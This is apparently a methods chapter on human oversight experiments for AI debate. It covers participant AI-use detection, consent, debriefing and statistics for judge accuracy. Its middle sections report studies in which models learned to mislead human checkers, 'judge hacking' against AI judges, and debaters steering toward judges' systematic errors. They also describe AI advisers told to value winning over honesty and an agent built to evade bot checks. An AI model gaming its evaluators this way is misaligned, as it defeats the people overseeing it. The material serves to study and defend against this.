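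Many tools for detecting AI use need written answers, but a judge's verdict is usually a click and a number. Prolific advertises a check with 98.7% precision, meaning that nearly all the answers it flags involved AI. The check works only on free text, and precision does not measure how many AI-assisted answers it misses. Rahman and colleagues required written feedback in every round, which gives researchers text to examine. Recchia and colleagues required screen recordings, but these cannot show what someone asks on a phone. Supervised live sessions are the safest option but also the most expensive.

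The evidence on cheaper countermeasures is mixed. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it, but suspected use was so rare without the request that the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but made the data worse, perhaps because people who would have pasted an answer typed a careless one instead. *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, a review of earlier studies, concluded that hidden questions and reCAPTCHA, a common bot filter, no longer work, but Zhang and colleagues found that hidden instructions and a recent version of reCAPTCHA were among their five best tests. Researchers evidently need to test their checks on real people and current agents shortly before a study begins.

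Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all their tests to build an agent that could evade them. It was never caught, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1, so nobody would profit from using it. Oversight experiments have less of this protection because they pay more. An hour-long session would cost more to fake than a short survey, but at £18.16 it might still be profitable. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, that is testing how pay and bonuses affect both fake respondents and real people's use of AI.

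Researchers must then decide what to do with suspicious answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) includes 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and about one in seven of those 44 had kept them without special treatment. But if long debates lead more people to use a chatbot than short consultancies do, removing suspicious answers has the same effect as the unequal dropout in the example above. Reporting results with and without these answers would show whether removing them changes the findings.

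### What participants are owed

Researchers can exclude an answer from the analysis and still pay for it. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. At the 2.4% error rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, withholding pay would leave about 24 of every 1,000 honest participants unpaid. Rejecting a submission can also lower the participant's approval rating, which other researchers use to decide who may take part in their studies.

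University researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval before they recruit anyone. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both obtained it. A committee at the Oxford Internet Institute and a board at AISI both reviewed the persuasion experiments. US federal rules cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so they generally don't apply to a company that pays for its own experiment. Universities often review studies without federal funding in a similar way.

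Whether paid labelling counts as human-subjects research depends on what the data are for. A company that pays people to rate answers is collecting information about the answers, but if it uses the same ratings to learn which arguments fool the raters, it is studying the raters. Recchia, who works at a small research company, and colleagues paid their freelancers like contractors but also gave them information sheets and obtained their written consent.

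Studies also differ in what they release. Carro and colleagues published their data and code. AISI's policy prevented Hackenburg and colleagues from releasing most of their transcripts, for two reasons. Conversations often contain personal data, and conversations paired with records of whose minds changed could help train more persuasive AI systems.

Consent is harder when telling participants everything would change the result. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system, nor did Carro and colleagues in their group discussions. Rilla and colleagues warn that people who merely suspect an AI system is involved may behave differently. Researchers can still state in the consent form that some partners may be AI systems and that some arguments may be false, without saying which.

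Debriefing matters especially in these experiments because some participants leave believing something false. Rahman and colleagues gave their AI advisers misinformation sources to cite and told them that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". Judges ended 40% of consultancies with the wrong answer to a question about a disease. The description of a session ends with the judge explaining the final verdict, and does not include telling judges the correct answer.

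The main article on the persuasion experiments does not mention debriefing either, though its follow-up results give a reason to debrief participants. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but had not disappeared. Factual beliefs may fade faster or slower than policy views, but researchers cannot assume that participants will stop believing a false claim without being corrected.

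Telling judges the right answer after every session trains them for the next one. Waiting until the end of the study avoids this but can leave them misinformed for weeks. In a study of medical claims, an early correction may be worth the loss of experimental control. Researchers must also be sure that the correction is right, and no domain experts had checked the statements that Carro and colleagues used. Participants who drop out need the correction too, but they won't reach the study's final page, so researchers have to send it to them through the recruitment platform.

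## Measuring agreement, accuracy and confidence

An experiment produces a list of verdicts, usually with a confidence rating for each. If researchers know the correct answers, they can calculate the judges' accuracy, which is the main result of most debate studies. But two protocols can produce the same accuracy even if judges under one of them often disagree with each other or are most confident when they are wrong.

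### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two judges read the same 100 debates and decide in each case whether a claim is true. The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, however, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

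κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what the judges would reach if each kept their own proportion of "yes" verdicts but spread them over the items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two pairs of judges who both agree on 90 items out of 100:

| | Each judge says "yes" to 50 | Each judge says "yes" to 90 |
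|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "no" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Expected agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

In the right-hand column, at least one judge said "no" to 15 items, but both said "no" to only five of them. If the judges are looking for rare faults in an AI system's work, those 15 items matter most, and the 90% agreement figure doesn't show how little the judges agree about them.

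Kappa also depends on how common each category is among the items. If two judges each classify 95% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.81 when half the items are faulty but only 0.61 when a tenth are. Comparing kappas from two protocols is therefore safe only if the items are the same, and it helps to publish the full table of counts.

Cohen's kappa needs the same two judges to rate every item, which rarely happens in oversight experiments. Most of Carro and colleagues' participants, for example, judged a single debate, so each debate had a different set of judges. Krippendorff's alpha can deal with this. It compares disagreement about the same item with the disagreement that would remain if researchers shuffled all the verdicts among the items:

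α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha works with any number of judges and with missing verdicts. It can also treat "probably true" versus "certainly true" as a smaller disagreement than "certainly true" versus "certainly false".

If judges give numbers, such as the probability that a claim is true, an intraclass correlation is usually the better choice. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Suppose the variance is 500, with 300 from the items, 60 from some judges rating everything higher than others, and 140 from everything else. The intraclass correlation is then 300/500, or 0.60. If only the ranking of the items matters, researchers can leave out the constant differences between judges, which gives 300/440, or 0.68. A paper should state which version it used. The same statistic can measure how alike one judge's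 answers are, which researchers need to know when they choose a sample size.

Some studies report only how often the whole panel agreed. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an AI jury for 60 debates between language models. The jury was unanimous in 38.3% of its decisions, though the paper's main findings do not rely on the jury. A unanimity rate is hard to interpret without the size of the panel, because three judges tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time and seven less than 2%.

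### Juries and shared mistakes

Judges can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If everyone on a panel treats a citation as proof, a debater who cites irrelevant papers will persuade them all of a false answer, and kappa will still be high.

The same problem limits how much a jury can improve on a single judge. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

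0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right 64.8% of the time, and a jury of seven such judges would reach 71.0%. By the Condorcet jury theorem, majorities of independent judges who are right more than half the time become more accurate as the jury grows. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority verdict is always the same as each judge's own, so accuracy stays at 60%.

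Judges who work independently can still make the same mistakes, because some questions mislead most judges. Suppose that each judge is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A jury of three deciding by majority vote gets 97.2% of the easy questions right but only 21.6% of the misleading ones, or 59.4% overall, slightly worse than one judge alone. Researchers who know only the average accuracy therefore can't predict whether a jury will help. They need several judges' verdicts on each question to see whether mistakes are concentrated on particular questions.

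AISI wants researchers to study several ways of pooling judgments, including combining judges' confidence-weighted answers and letting judges talk before they rate. Pooling corrects mistakes that differ between judges, such as lapses of attention. It does little about a bias that most people have.

### Mistakes that a debater can look for

So far the questions have been fixed in advance, but training rewards an AI system for finding the ones that judges get wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how standard training on human preferences affects people's ability to check a model's work. Participants had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training was not meant to make the model deceptive, but it raised the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that judges accept) by 24.1% on questions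 about QuALITY stories and by 18.3% on programming problems, while the model got no better at either task.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, followed the same process step by step with AI judges. One language model solved school mathematics problems, and a second judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the reference answer. Training rewarded the first model whenever the judge approved. In one pairing, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. The same model was capable of improving, since its accuracy rose by about five points when Wang rewarded it for being correct instead. Even the strongest judge went from accepting 22% of this model's wrong answers at first to accepting 54% late in training. One of these solutions correctly found that three people had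 drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

A judge's error rate depends on which answers the judge sees, so it can change as training changes those answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that training with debate will lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an AISI post, explains why human error is hard to measure. Asking more often averages out a judge's random mistakes, but not systematic ones. Assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without knowing which, doesn't limit the error rate in a debate. A judge who is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask could be wrong about every question in a debate if the debaters have learned to steer towards that 1%.

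The post suggests changing the rules to allow for this. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that would still succeed if the judge were wrong about any such set. Deciding which questions to count is difficult. Researchers can watch trained debaters to see which questions they steer towards, but they still have to assume that the judge's error rate on those questions is low. Testing judges on ordinary questions is therefore not enough, and experimenters should include some questions from debaters who have practised against similar judges.

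Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. But a majority vote preserves any bias the jurors share, and adding more jurors with the same bias doesn't help. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse the jurors must be, whether they should deliberate, and whether people and AI systems should serve together. Carro and colleagues' panels offer early evidence on all four questions.

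Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial to test the worst case, meaning the most damaging claims an adversary could reach. Average accuracy is least informative here. If three jurors are each wrong about 10% of questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about only 2.8%. But a debater who can choose where the argument ends up can still mislead the jury by steering it to any one question in that 2.8%. The jury is safe from such a debater only if no two jurors are ever wrong about the same question.

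### Telling true from false, and readiness to believe

A higher false positive rate can mean that judges have become worse at telling good answers from bad, or that they have become readier to accept everything. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of true claims a judge accepts, and the false alarm rate F, the share of false claims the judge accepts. A function called z converts each rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Then

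d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures the ability to tell true from false, and is 0 for a judge who can't. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much convincing the judge needs. A negative criterion means a general readiness to believe. Here are three imaginary judges, each of whom sees equal numbers of true and false claims:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
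|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 84% | 97.7% | 74% |
| False claims accepted | 16% | 50% | 26% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% | 74% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Criterion | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

B and C are equally accurate but need different help. B can tell true from false as well as A can, and would match A's accuracy by demanding stronger arguments before accepting a claim. Researchers could encourage this by penalizing false acceptances more heavily. C wouldn't become more accurate by being stricter, and needs better evidence or a better protocol.

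The earlier human studies did not report d′, but their consultancy results allow a rough estimate. Rahman and colleagues' judges sided with the adviser in 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.66 and a criterion of −0.66. For the human advisers in the study by Michael and colleagues, the rates were about 88% and 40%, which gives a d′ of 1.43 and a criterion of −0.46. The negative criterion in both studies means that judges were biased towards agreeing with the adviser.

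In a debate, both sides want the judge to believe them, so general credulity favours neither. The judge can also compare two arguments. If each provides separate evidence, the theory predicts an accuracy of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. A judge who is no better at assessing a single argument should therefore be right in 84% of Michael and colleagues' debates and 68% of Rahman and colleagues'. The actual accuracies were 84% and 70%.

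This is a rough calculation that pools very different judges and questions, and two close matches could be luck. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges in consultancies had a d′ of about zero, which predicts 50% accuracy in debate. Actual accuracy was 57.6%, though chance could explain the gap. Still, the results fit the earlier explanation that debate helps mainly by letting judges hear both sides, and they suggest that rebuttals may add little.

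One proposal would apply signal detection to the individual claims within a debate. Judges would rate the truth of each claim as it came up, along with their confidence, before choosing a winner. Each debate would then supply many observations instead of one, so researchers could estimate d′ for individual judges and see which kinds of claim misled them. The proposal also uses meta-d′, which measures how well a judge's confidence distinguishes their correct verdicts from their incorrect ones. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 if the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the verdicts, and lower if the judge has poor insight into their own mistakes.

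Scoring judges on the small claims within a debate would be worth trying, but someone would have to establish the truth of every claim, and claims within one debate are not independent. Judges can also be right about the small claims and still reach the wrong verdict. In the OpenAI physics debates, dishonest debaters sometimes won by dividing up a problem misleadingly and then saying only true things about the parts.

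When a judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, researchers can use a related measure, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across Wang's 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers later (rank correlation −0.69). Being able to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore seems to offer some protection, but not much. The strongest judge began with an AUC of 0.87 against the model that later got 54% of its wrong answers accepted.

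### Whether confidence means anything

Calibration is the match between how confident judges say they are and how often they are right. Suppose a judge claims to be 90% sure of every verdict and is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, the measure of squared error that Rahman and colleagues used, is then

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

This score of 0.25 is no better than answering "50%" to everything, because the judge's overconfidence has cancelled out the benefit of being right 70% of the time. If the judge had reported 70% confidence, the score would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so this part of the score measures only miscalibration.

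A judge can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who always says "50%" on two-answer questions with the answers in random order is perfectly calibrated but provides no information. Suppose two judges are both right 72.5% of the time. The first is 72.5% sure of every verdict. The second is 95% sure of half the verdicts and correct on 95% of those, and guesses on the rest, reporting 50% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.20 and the second 0.15, where lower is better. The second scores better because only that judge's confidence separates the reliable verdicts from the guesses.

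Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic rule instead. Both rules reward honest probabilities, but the logarithmic rule penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong answer more heavily. Its penalty for being wrong at 99% is about twice its penalty at 90%, whereas the Brier penalty is only about a fifth larger. The logarithmic rule therefore suits settings where one confident false approval could do great harm. However, a single careless "100%" on a wrong answer incurs an infinite penalty, so experimenters have to cap the scale.

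The wording of the confidence question matters as much as the formula. Michael and colleagues' judges assigned a probability to each answer, so a guess was 50%. Carro and colleagues asked for a number from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident". A participant who is guessing between two statements might reasonably enter 0, 20 or 50 on that scale. Researchers can use these ratings to rank verdicts by confidence, but they can't treat them as probabilities or compute a Brier score from them.

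Confidence ratings can be useful for their order alone. When Carro and colleagues kept only the post-debate verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%. However, this left only 27.6% of the verdicts, so someone would still have to resolve almost three-quarters of the questions, and a quarter of the confident verdicts were wrong.

AISI suggests two ways to use confidence in training. Developers could give less weight to verdicts a person is unsure of, or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second method requires a record of each person's answers to questions with known answers. Both can backfire when a mistaken belief makes people confident. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges false beliefs through their instructions, and those judges were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so weighting by confidence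 would have made their errors count for more.

### Without an answer key

Nobody knows the right answers to the questions that oversight is meant for, but researchers can still measure how often judges agree, which puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. If exactly one of two answers is right and two judges disagree, one of them must be wrong. Judges who disagree on 10 questions out of 100 have made at least 10 mistakes between them, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 95%. It can be far lower, since they may both be wrong about the other 90.

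Researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence without knowing which answer is right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* relies on the fact that only one side can win, so a model debating a copy of itself has a 50% chance. If both copies expect to win, they are overconfident, whatever the topic. Researchers could check human judges in a similar way by asking one group how likely the first of two answers is to be correct and a comparable group how likely the second is. If the averages add up to 130%, people are overestimating by 15 points on average, but a total of 100% would not prove that they are well calibrated.

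Experimenters can also show a judge the same debate with the arguments in the opposite order. One of Carro and colleagues' smaller AI judges, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Experimenters could have detected this bias without knowing the correct answers, by comparing the judge's verdicts across the two orders.

Without known correct answers, nobody can calculate d′, a false positive rate or a Brier score. A rising acceptance rate is especially misleading, because in Wang's experiment it would have looked like progress. Researchers usually address this by mixing in some items with known answers, such as reports into which they have inserted errors, and measuring how well judges catch those errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among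 those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes may not resemble human ones. Judges who catch every inserted error may still miss these mistakes.

A reader of *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raised the same difficulty about ε, asking how an experiment could measure it when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply offered two partial solutions. If researchers know which questions will come up, they can get better answers to some of them from a larger team with more expertise and time, then check ordinary judges against those answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. That would set the allowance for human error near the highest value at which the protocol still makes progress, without guaranteeing that judges err as rarely as the protocol assumes.

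## Sample size and statistical analysis

Accuracy and error rates are estimates from a limited number of answers, and they would have differed somewhat with other judges or other questions. Machine-learning researchers often ignore this. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing model evaluations, criticizes publishing benchmark scores without error bars. It cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, can more than triple once the calculation allows for related answers. If the standard error is really three times as large as reported, the data contain only a ninth as much information as they seem to.

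Researchers who use paid judges need to work out beforehand how many answers they need, whereas in benchmark work they can often make up for a small sample cheaply by running more questions.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time with consultancy, and a team wants to know whether debate raises this to 70%. By convention, the team calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. It also wants 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting the improvement if it exists. The number of independent answers it needs in each condition is

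n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the extra 0.84 gives a real improvement an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in right-or-wrong answers. With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7, n is about 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 353 answers per condition.

Smaller effects require larger samples to detect. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 answers per condition, while detecting one from 60% to 80% would take about 80.

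With only 100 answers per condition, the team would detect a true ten-point improvement 32% of the time. Whenever it did, it would overstate the improvement, because only a gap of about 13 points or more is significant at that sample size. The 2023 study by Michael and colleagues compared 154 debates with 96 consultancies. Even if all those verdicts were independent, a study of that size would detect a true ten-point advantage for debate slightly less than half the time. Its significant result is still evidence for debate, but the true advantage may well be smaller than the ten points it measured.

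### Several answers from one judge

Ten answers from one judge are not independent, because a careful judge is more likely to get all of them right. They are an example of clustered data. If each judge answers m questions, and ρ is the intraclass correlation between one judge's answers, researchers multiply the required number of answers by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten questions per judge and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The team then needs about 671 answers per condition instead of 353, which means 68 judges.

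| Questions per judge | Design effect | Answers per condition | Judges per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 353 | 353 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 671 | 68 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 2,084 | 42 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 3,850 | 39 |

Asking each judge ten questions instead of one greatly reduces the number of judges needed, but going from 50 to 100 questions barely reduces it further. The team would need about 36 judges per condition however many questions each one answered, because with fewer it could not reliably estimate how well judges perform in general.

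A within-subjects design needs fewer judges. If each judge answers five questions after debates and five after consultancies, differences in general ability cancel out, and the team needs about 64 judges in total instead of 136. This estimate assumes that debate helps every judge equally and that judges don't carry lessons from one protocol to the other.

The design effect is also useful for checking published results. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy. If all 896 sessions were independent, the p-value would be about 0.001. But judges averaged about nine debates or seven consultancies each. With a ρ of 0.1, the standard error grows from 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points and the p-value rises to about 0.01, so the ten-point gap is fairly robust to clustering by judge.

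### Many judges and few questions

Questions cause clustering too. Suppose debate's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a team tests ten questions under both protocols with so many judges that it knows the benefit on each question exactly. Its estimate of the average benefit on other questions of the same kind still has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 12 points in each direction. Hiring another thousand judges wouldn't narrow the interval, but using 100 questions would reduce it to about four points in each direction.

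In oversight experiments, questions can vary much more than judges do. Recchia and colleagues had freelancers check GPT-4's answers in their main experiment. On the scale of their statistical model, they estimated a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants, so the variance between questions was nearly nine times as large.

The participants' scores show the same thing. If everyone had been equally able and had an independent 74% chance of answering each of the 48 questions correctly, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about six percentage points. The actual standard deviations were six points in one group and four in the other. This is what one would expect if most people usually accepted the model's answer, and it means that extra questions would have been more useful than extra participants for nearly every purpose.

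Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, but these covered only ten topics. For participants who answered a question related to the one debated, they accounted for this by repeatedly drawing whole topics at random from their data, with repeats, and recalculating accuracy each time. This resampling gave an interval of 49% to 67%. Their main before-and-after test of debate, however, treats the 92 judges as independent, even though about nine people judged each topic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same resampling method for AI evaluations, drawing each question together with all its paraphrases.

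### A model with terms for judges and questions

A mixed-effects logistic model can handle both kinds of clustering at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁D + u + v

The left side is the log-odds of p, the probability that a particular judge answers a particular question correctly. Taking the log-odds converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value.

On the right, β₀ sets the accuracy of an average judge on an average question under consultancy. If that accuracy is 60%, β₀ is 0.41. D is 1 for a debate and 0 for a consultancy, so β₁ is the effect of debate. A β₁ of 0.44 raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. Statisticians call β₀ and β₁ fixed effects because they are the same for every judge.

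The last two terms are random effects. Each judge has a value of u, which is positive for good judges, and each question has a value of v, which is negative for hard questions. The model estimates how widely these values vary. On a question with a v of −1, for example, an average judge would be right 36% of the time with consultancy and 46% with debate.

Rahman and colleagues included a random effect for the judge but none for the claim. Their models therefore account for the uncertainty from sampling judges but not from sampling only 121 claims, so the uncertainty they report may be too small when the results are applied to debate on other claims.

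The model above also assumes that debate has the same effect on the log-odds scale for every judge and question. Researchers relax this assumption by adding random slopes, which let β₁ vary across judges and questions.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether a list of points to check helped participants improve between their first and last estimates. Participants with the list improved slightly less. The p-value for this difference was 0.09 in a simple comparison of each participant's average improvement and 0.010 in a mixed-effects model of the same experiment. The estimated difference was almost the same (0.17 and 0.16 on the log-odds scale), but the standard error was about 0.09 in the simple comparison and 0.060 in the model. The model's standard error was probably smaller because the model let participants start from different levels but not improve by different amounts. The simple comparison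 is more trustworthy here.

More complicated models also need more data. Recchia and colleagues fitted models with random effects to their first experiment, in which each person answered only four questions. Some of these models failed to converge, meaning that the software could not find a stable solution. The researchers also reported simpler models without random effects, which are easier to fit but treat the four answers from one person as independent. For the main experiment, they decided in advance when they would switch to a simpler model.

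Researchers estimate the power of such a design by simulation, because no short formula gives it. They generate simulated data in which debate has the effect they hope to detect, analyse it as they plan to analyse the real data, and repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result. Recchia and colleagues did this before their main experiment and estimated that 106 participants would give 90% power to detect an improvement of four questions out of 48.

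### The power analysis and tests in one debate study

Carro and colleagues used a more conventional power analysis. They had ten groups of participants, one for each combination of five conditions and two kinds of prior belief. They calculated that they would need 200 people, or 20 per group, to detect an interaction, meaning that the differences between the conditions depend on what people believed beforehand.

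Carro and colleagues' power analysis assumed a "medium" effect (Cohen's f = 0.25). For right-or-wrong answers with accuracy near 50%, that is a gap of about 25 percentage points between two equal groups. Debate studies have usually found smaller gaps between protocols. The study ended up with 507 participants, well above its minimum, but only 92 were in the basic debate condition and 80 in consultancy. Comparing those two groups gave 80% power to detect only differences of about 21 points or more. The published results for human judges do not include the interaction that the power analysis was designed to detect.

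To test whether judges improved after a debate, Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two answers from the same person. Only people who changed their answer affect the result. Of the 92 debate judges, 23 changed their answer: 19 from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If debate made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about three times in a thousand. In consultancy, 16 people changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, which is consistent with chance.

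Pairing the answers makes the test more sensitive here. If 92 people had answered before a debate and a different 92 afterwards, with the same accuracy figures, the p-value would have been about 0.025 instead of 0.003. But the test cannot show why people changed their answers. Some might have corrected themselves without a debate, just from being asked the question again. A control group that answers twice without reading anything would measure how often this happens.

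People who discuss a question in a group influence each other, so McNemar's test would overstate the evidence. Carro and colleagues therefore used a test that counts discussion rooms instead of people. They calculated each room's net gain in right answers and compared the total with the totals expected if each room's gain were equally likely to have been a loss.

Suppose five rooms have net gains of 2, 1, 1, 1 and −1, for a total of 4. Two people in the first room changed to the right answer, perhaps because one persuaded the other. Of the 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the five rooms, ten give a total at least as far from zero as 4, so the p-value is 10/32, or 0.31. Treating the six people who switched as independent would give 0.22.

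### Correcting for many tests

Carro and colleagues ran dozens of tests. If a team runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, with a 5% threshold for each, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive in a family of tests at or below 5%.

To apply the Holm correction, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, they multiply the smallest by four, the next by three and the next by two, and leave the largest unchanged. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match. For example, 0.003, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 become 0.012, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.30, which reduces the number of values below 0.05 from three to one.

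Debate's p-value rose from about 0.003 to 0.028 after the correction, so the gain was still significant. The 127 people who discussed the question in human groups also read a debate first, and their accuracy rose by 11 points, with 21 people changing from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Treating these people as independent would give an uncorrected p-value of about 0.01, but the reported value was 0.118 with the room-level test and the Holm correction.

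The first and second groups had both read the same kind of debate and had not yet talked to anyone, so their results don't show that debate helped only the first group. A third group of 105 people read a debate before a discussion with two AI models, and their accuracy rose by four points. The paper's abstract reports the largest of the three gains, 16 points. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is a better estimate of the gain after reading a debate.

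### A gain in one group and none in the other

Carro and colleagues write that debate improves accuracy, "whereas consultancy does not". The improvement was significant only in the debate group. This doesn't show that debate is better than consultancy, because the difference between the two groups may itself be due to chance. To compare the protocols, researchers must test that difference directly. The paper reports such a test for AI judges, which found no difference, but not for human judges.

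The published counts allow three versions of the comparison for people:

| Comparison of 92 debate and 80 consultancy judges | Debate's advantage | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 points | −6 to +24 | 0.24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for the first answer | 12 points | −1 to +26 | 0.07 |
| Change in accuracy | 19 points | +2 to +36 | 0.03 |

Only the last is significant, and none of the p-values is corrected for trying three versions. The results differ because the debate group started ten points lower. Comparing final accuracy ignores this disadvantage, while comparing changes overcompensates for it, because a group that starts low can gain just by guessing again. The middle version is the fairest because it compares people who gave the same first answer.

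Adding the other two groups that read debates nearly removes the difference in starting accuracy. Debate's advantage is then 10 points in final accuracy and 13 points in change in accuracy, both with p-values of about 0.1. Debate probably worked better than consultancy in this study, but with only 80 people in the consultancy condition, the data do not establish this. The paper also describes randomly assigning participants to questions but not to protocols, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

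The same caution applies to Rahman and colleagues' finding that debate's advantage over consultancy was significant among mainstream judges but not among sceptics. They describe the benefits as most pronounced for the mainstream judges, but when they tested the interaction, the p-value was 0.13. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if debate's advantage were the same in both groups, was 1.55, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.74. Debate may therefore have helped both groups equally.

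Interactions are hard to detect because they compare two differences, each measured on half the participants. A team needs about four times as many participants to detect an interaction as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

### Showing that two protocols are equally good

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof of equality. Carro and colleagues found similar accuracy on debated and related statements, and inferred that the benefit of debate transfers from one to the other. But the interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. If people were 13 points better on the debated statement, most of the 16-point gain in that condition would not transfer.

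To show that two results are practically the same, researchers use an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say five percentage points. They claim equivalence only if the confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies entirely within five points of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses bounds fixed in advance. With accuracy near 58%, showing equivalence to within five points requires about 1,670 independent answers per condition, and showing it to within ten points requires about 420, compared with the 92 and 89 that Carro and colleagues had.

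A null result can still be informative if the study is large enough. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, the checklist made almost no difference to accuracy. Because each of the 106 participants answered 48 questions, the interval for the effect is narrow, from roughly three percentage points worse with the checklist to one point better. On those questions, the checklist could not have helped by more than about a point on average, though the result might differ on others.

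### Deciding before seeing the data

With any of these methods, researchers still have to choose whether to compare final accuracy or the change in accuracy, whether to exclude people who answered quickly, and whether to analyse one group separately. If they choose after seeing the results, they may pick whichever analysis is significant without meaning to mislead anyone. The reported p-value is then too low, because it doesn't account for the other analyses.

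Stopping early can also produce false positives. Suppose a team checks its results after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. It will find a significant effect about 14% of the time even when there is none. Researchers can safely look early if they set stricter thresholds beforehand.
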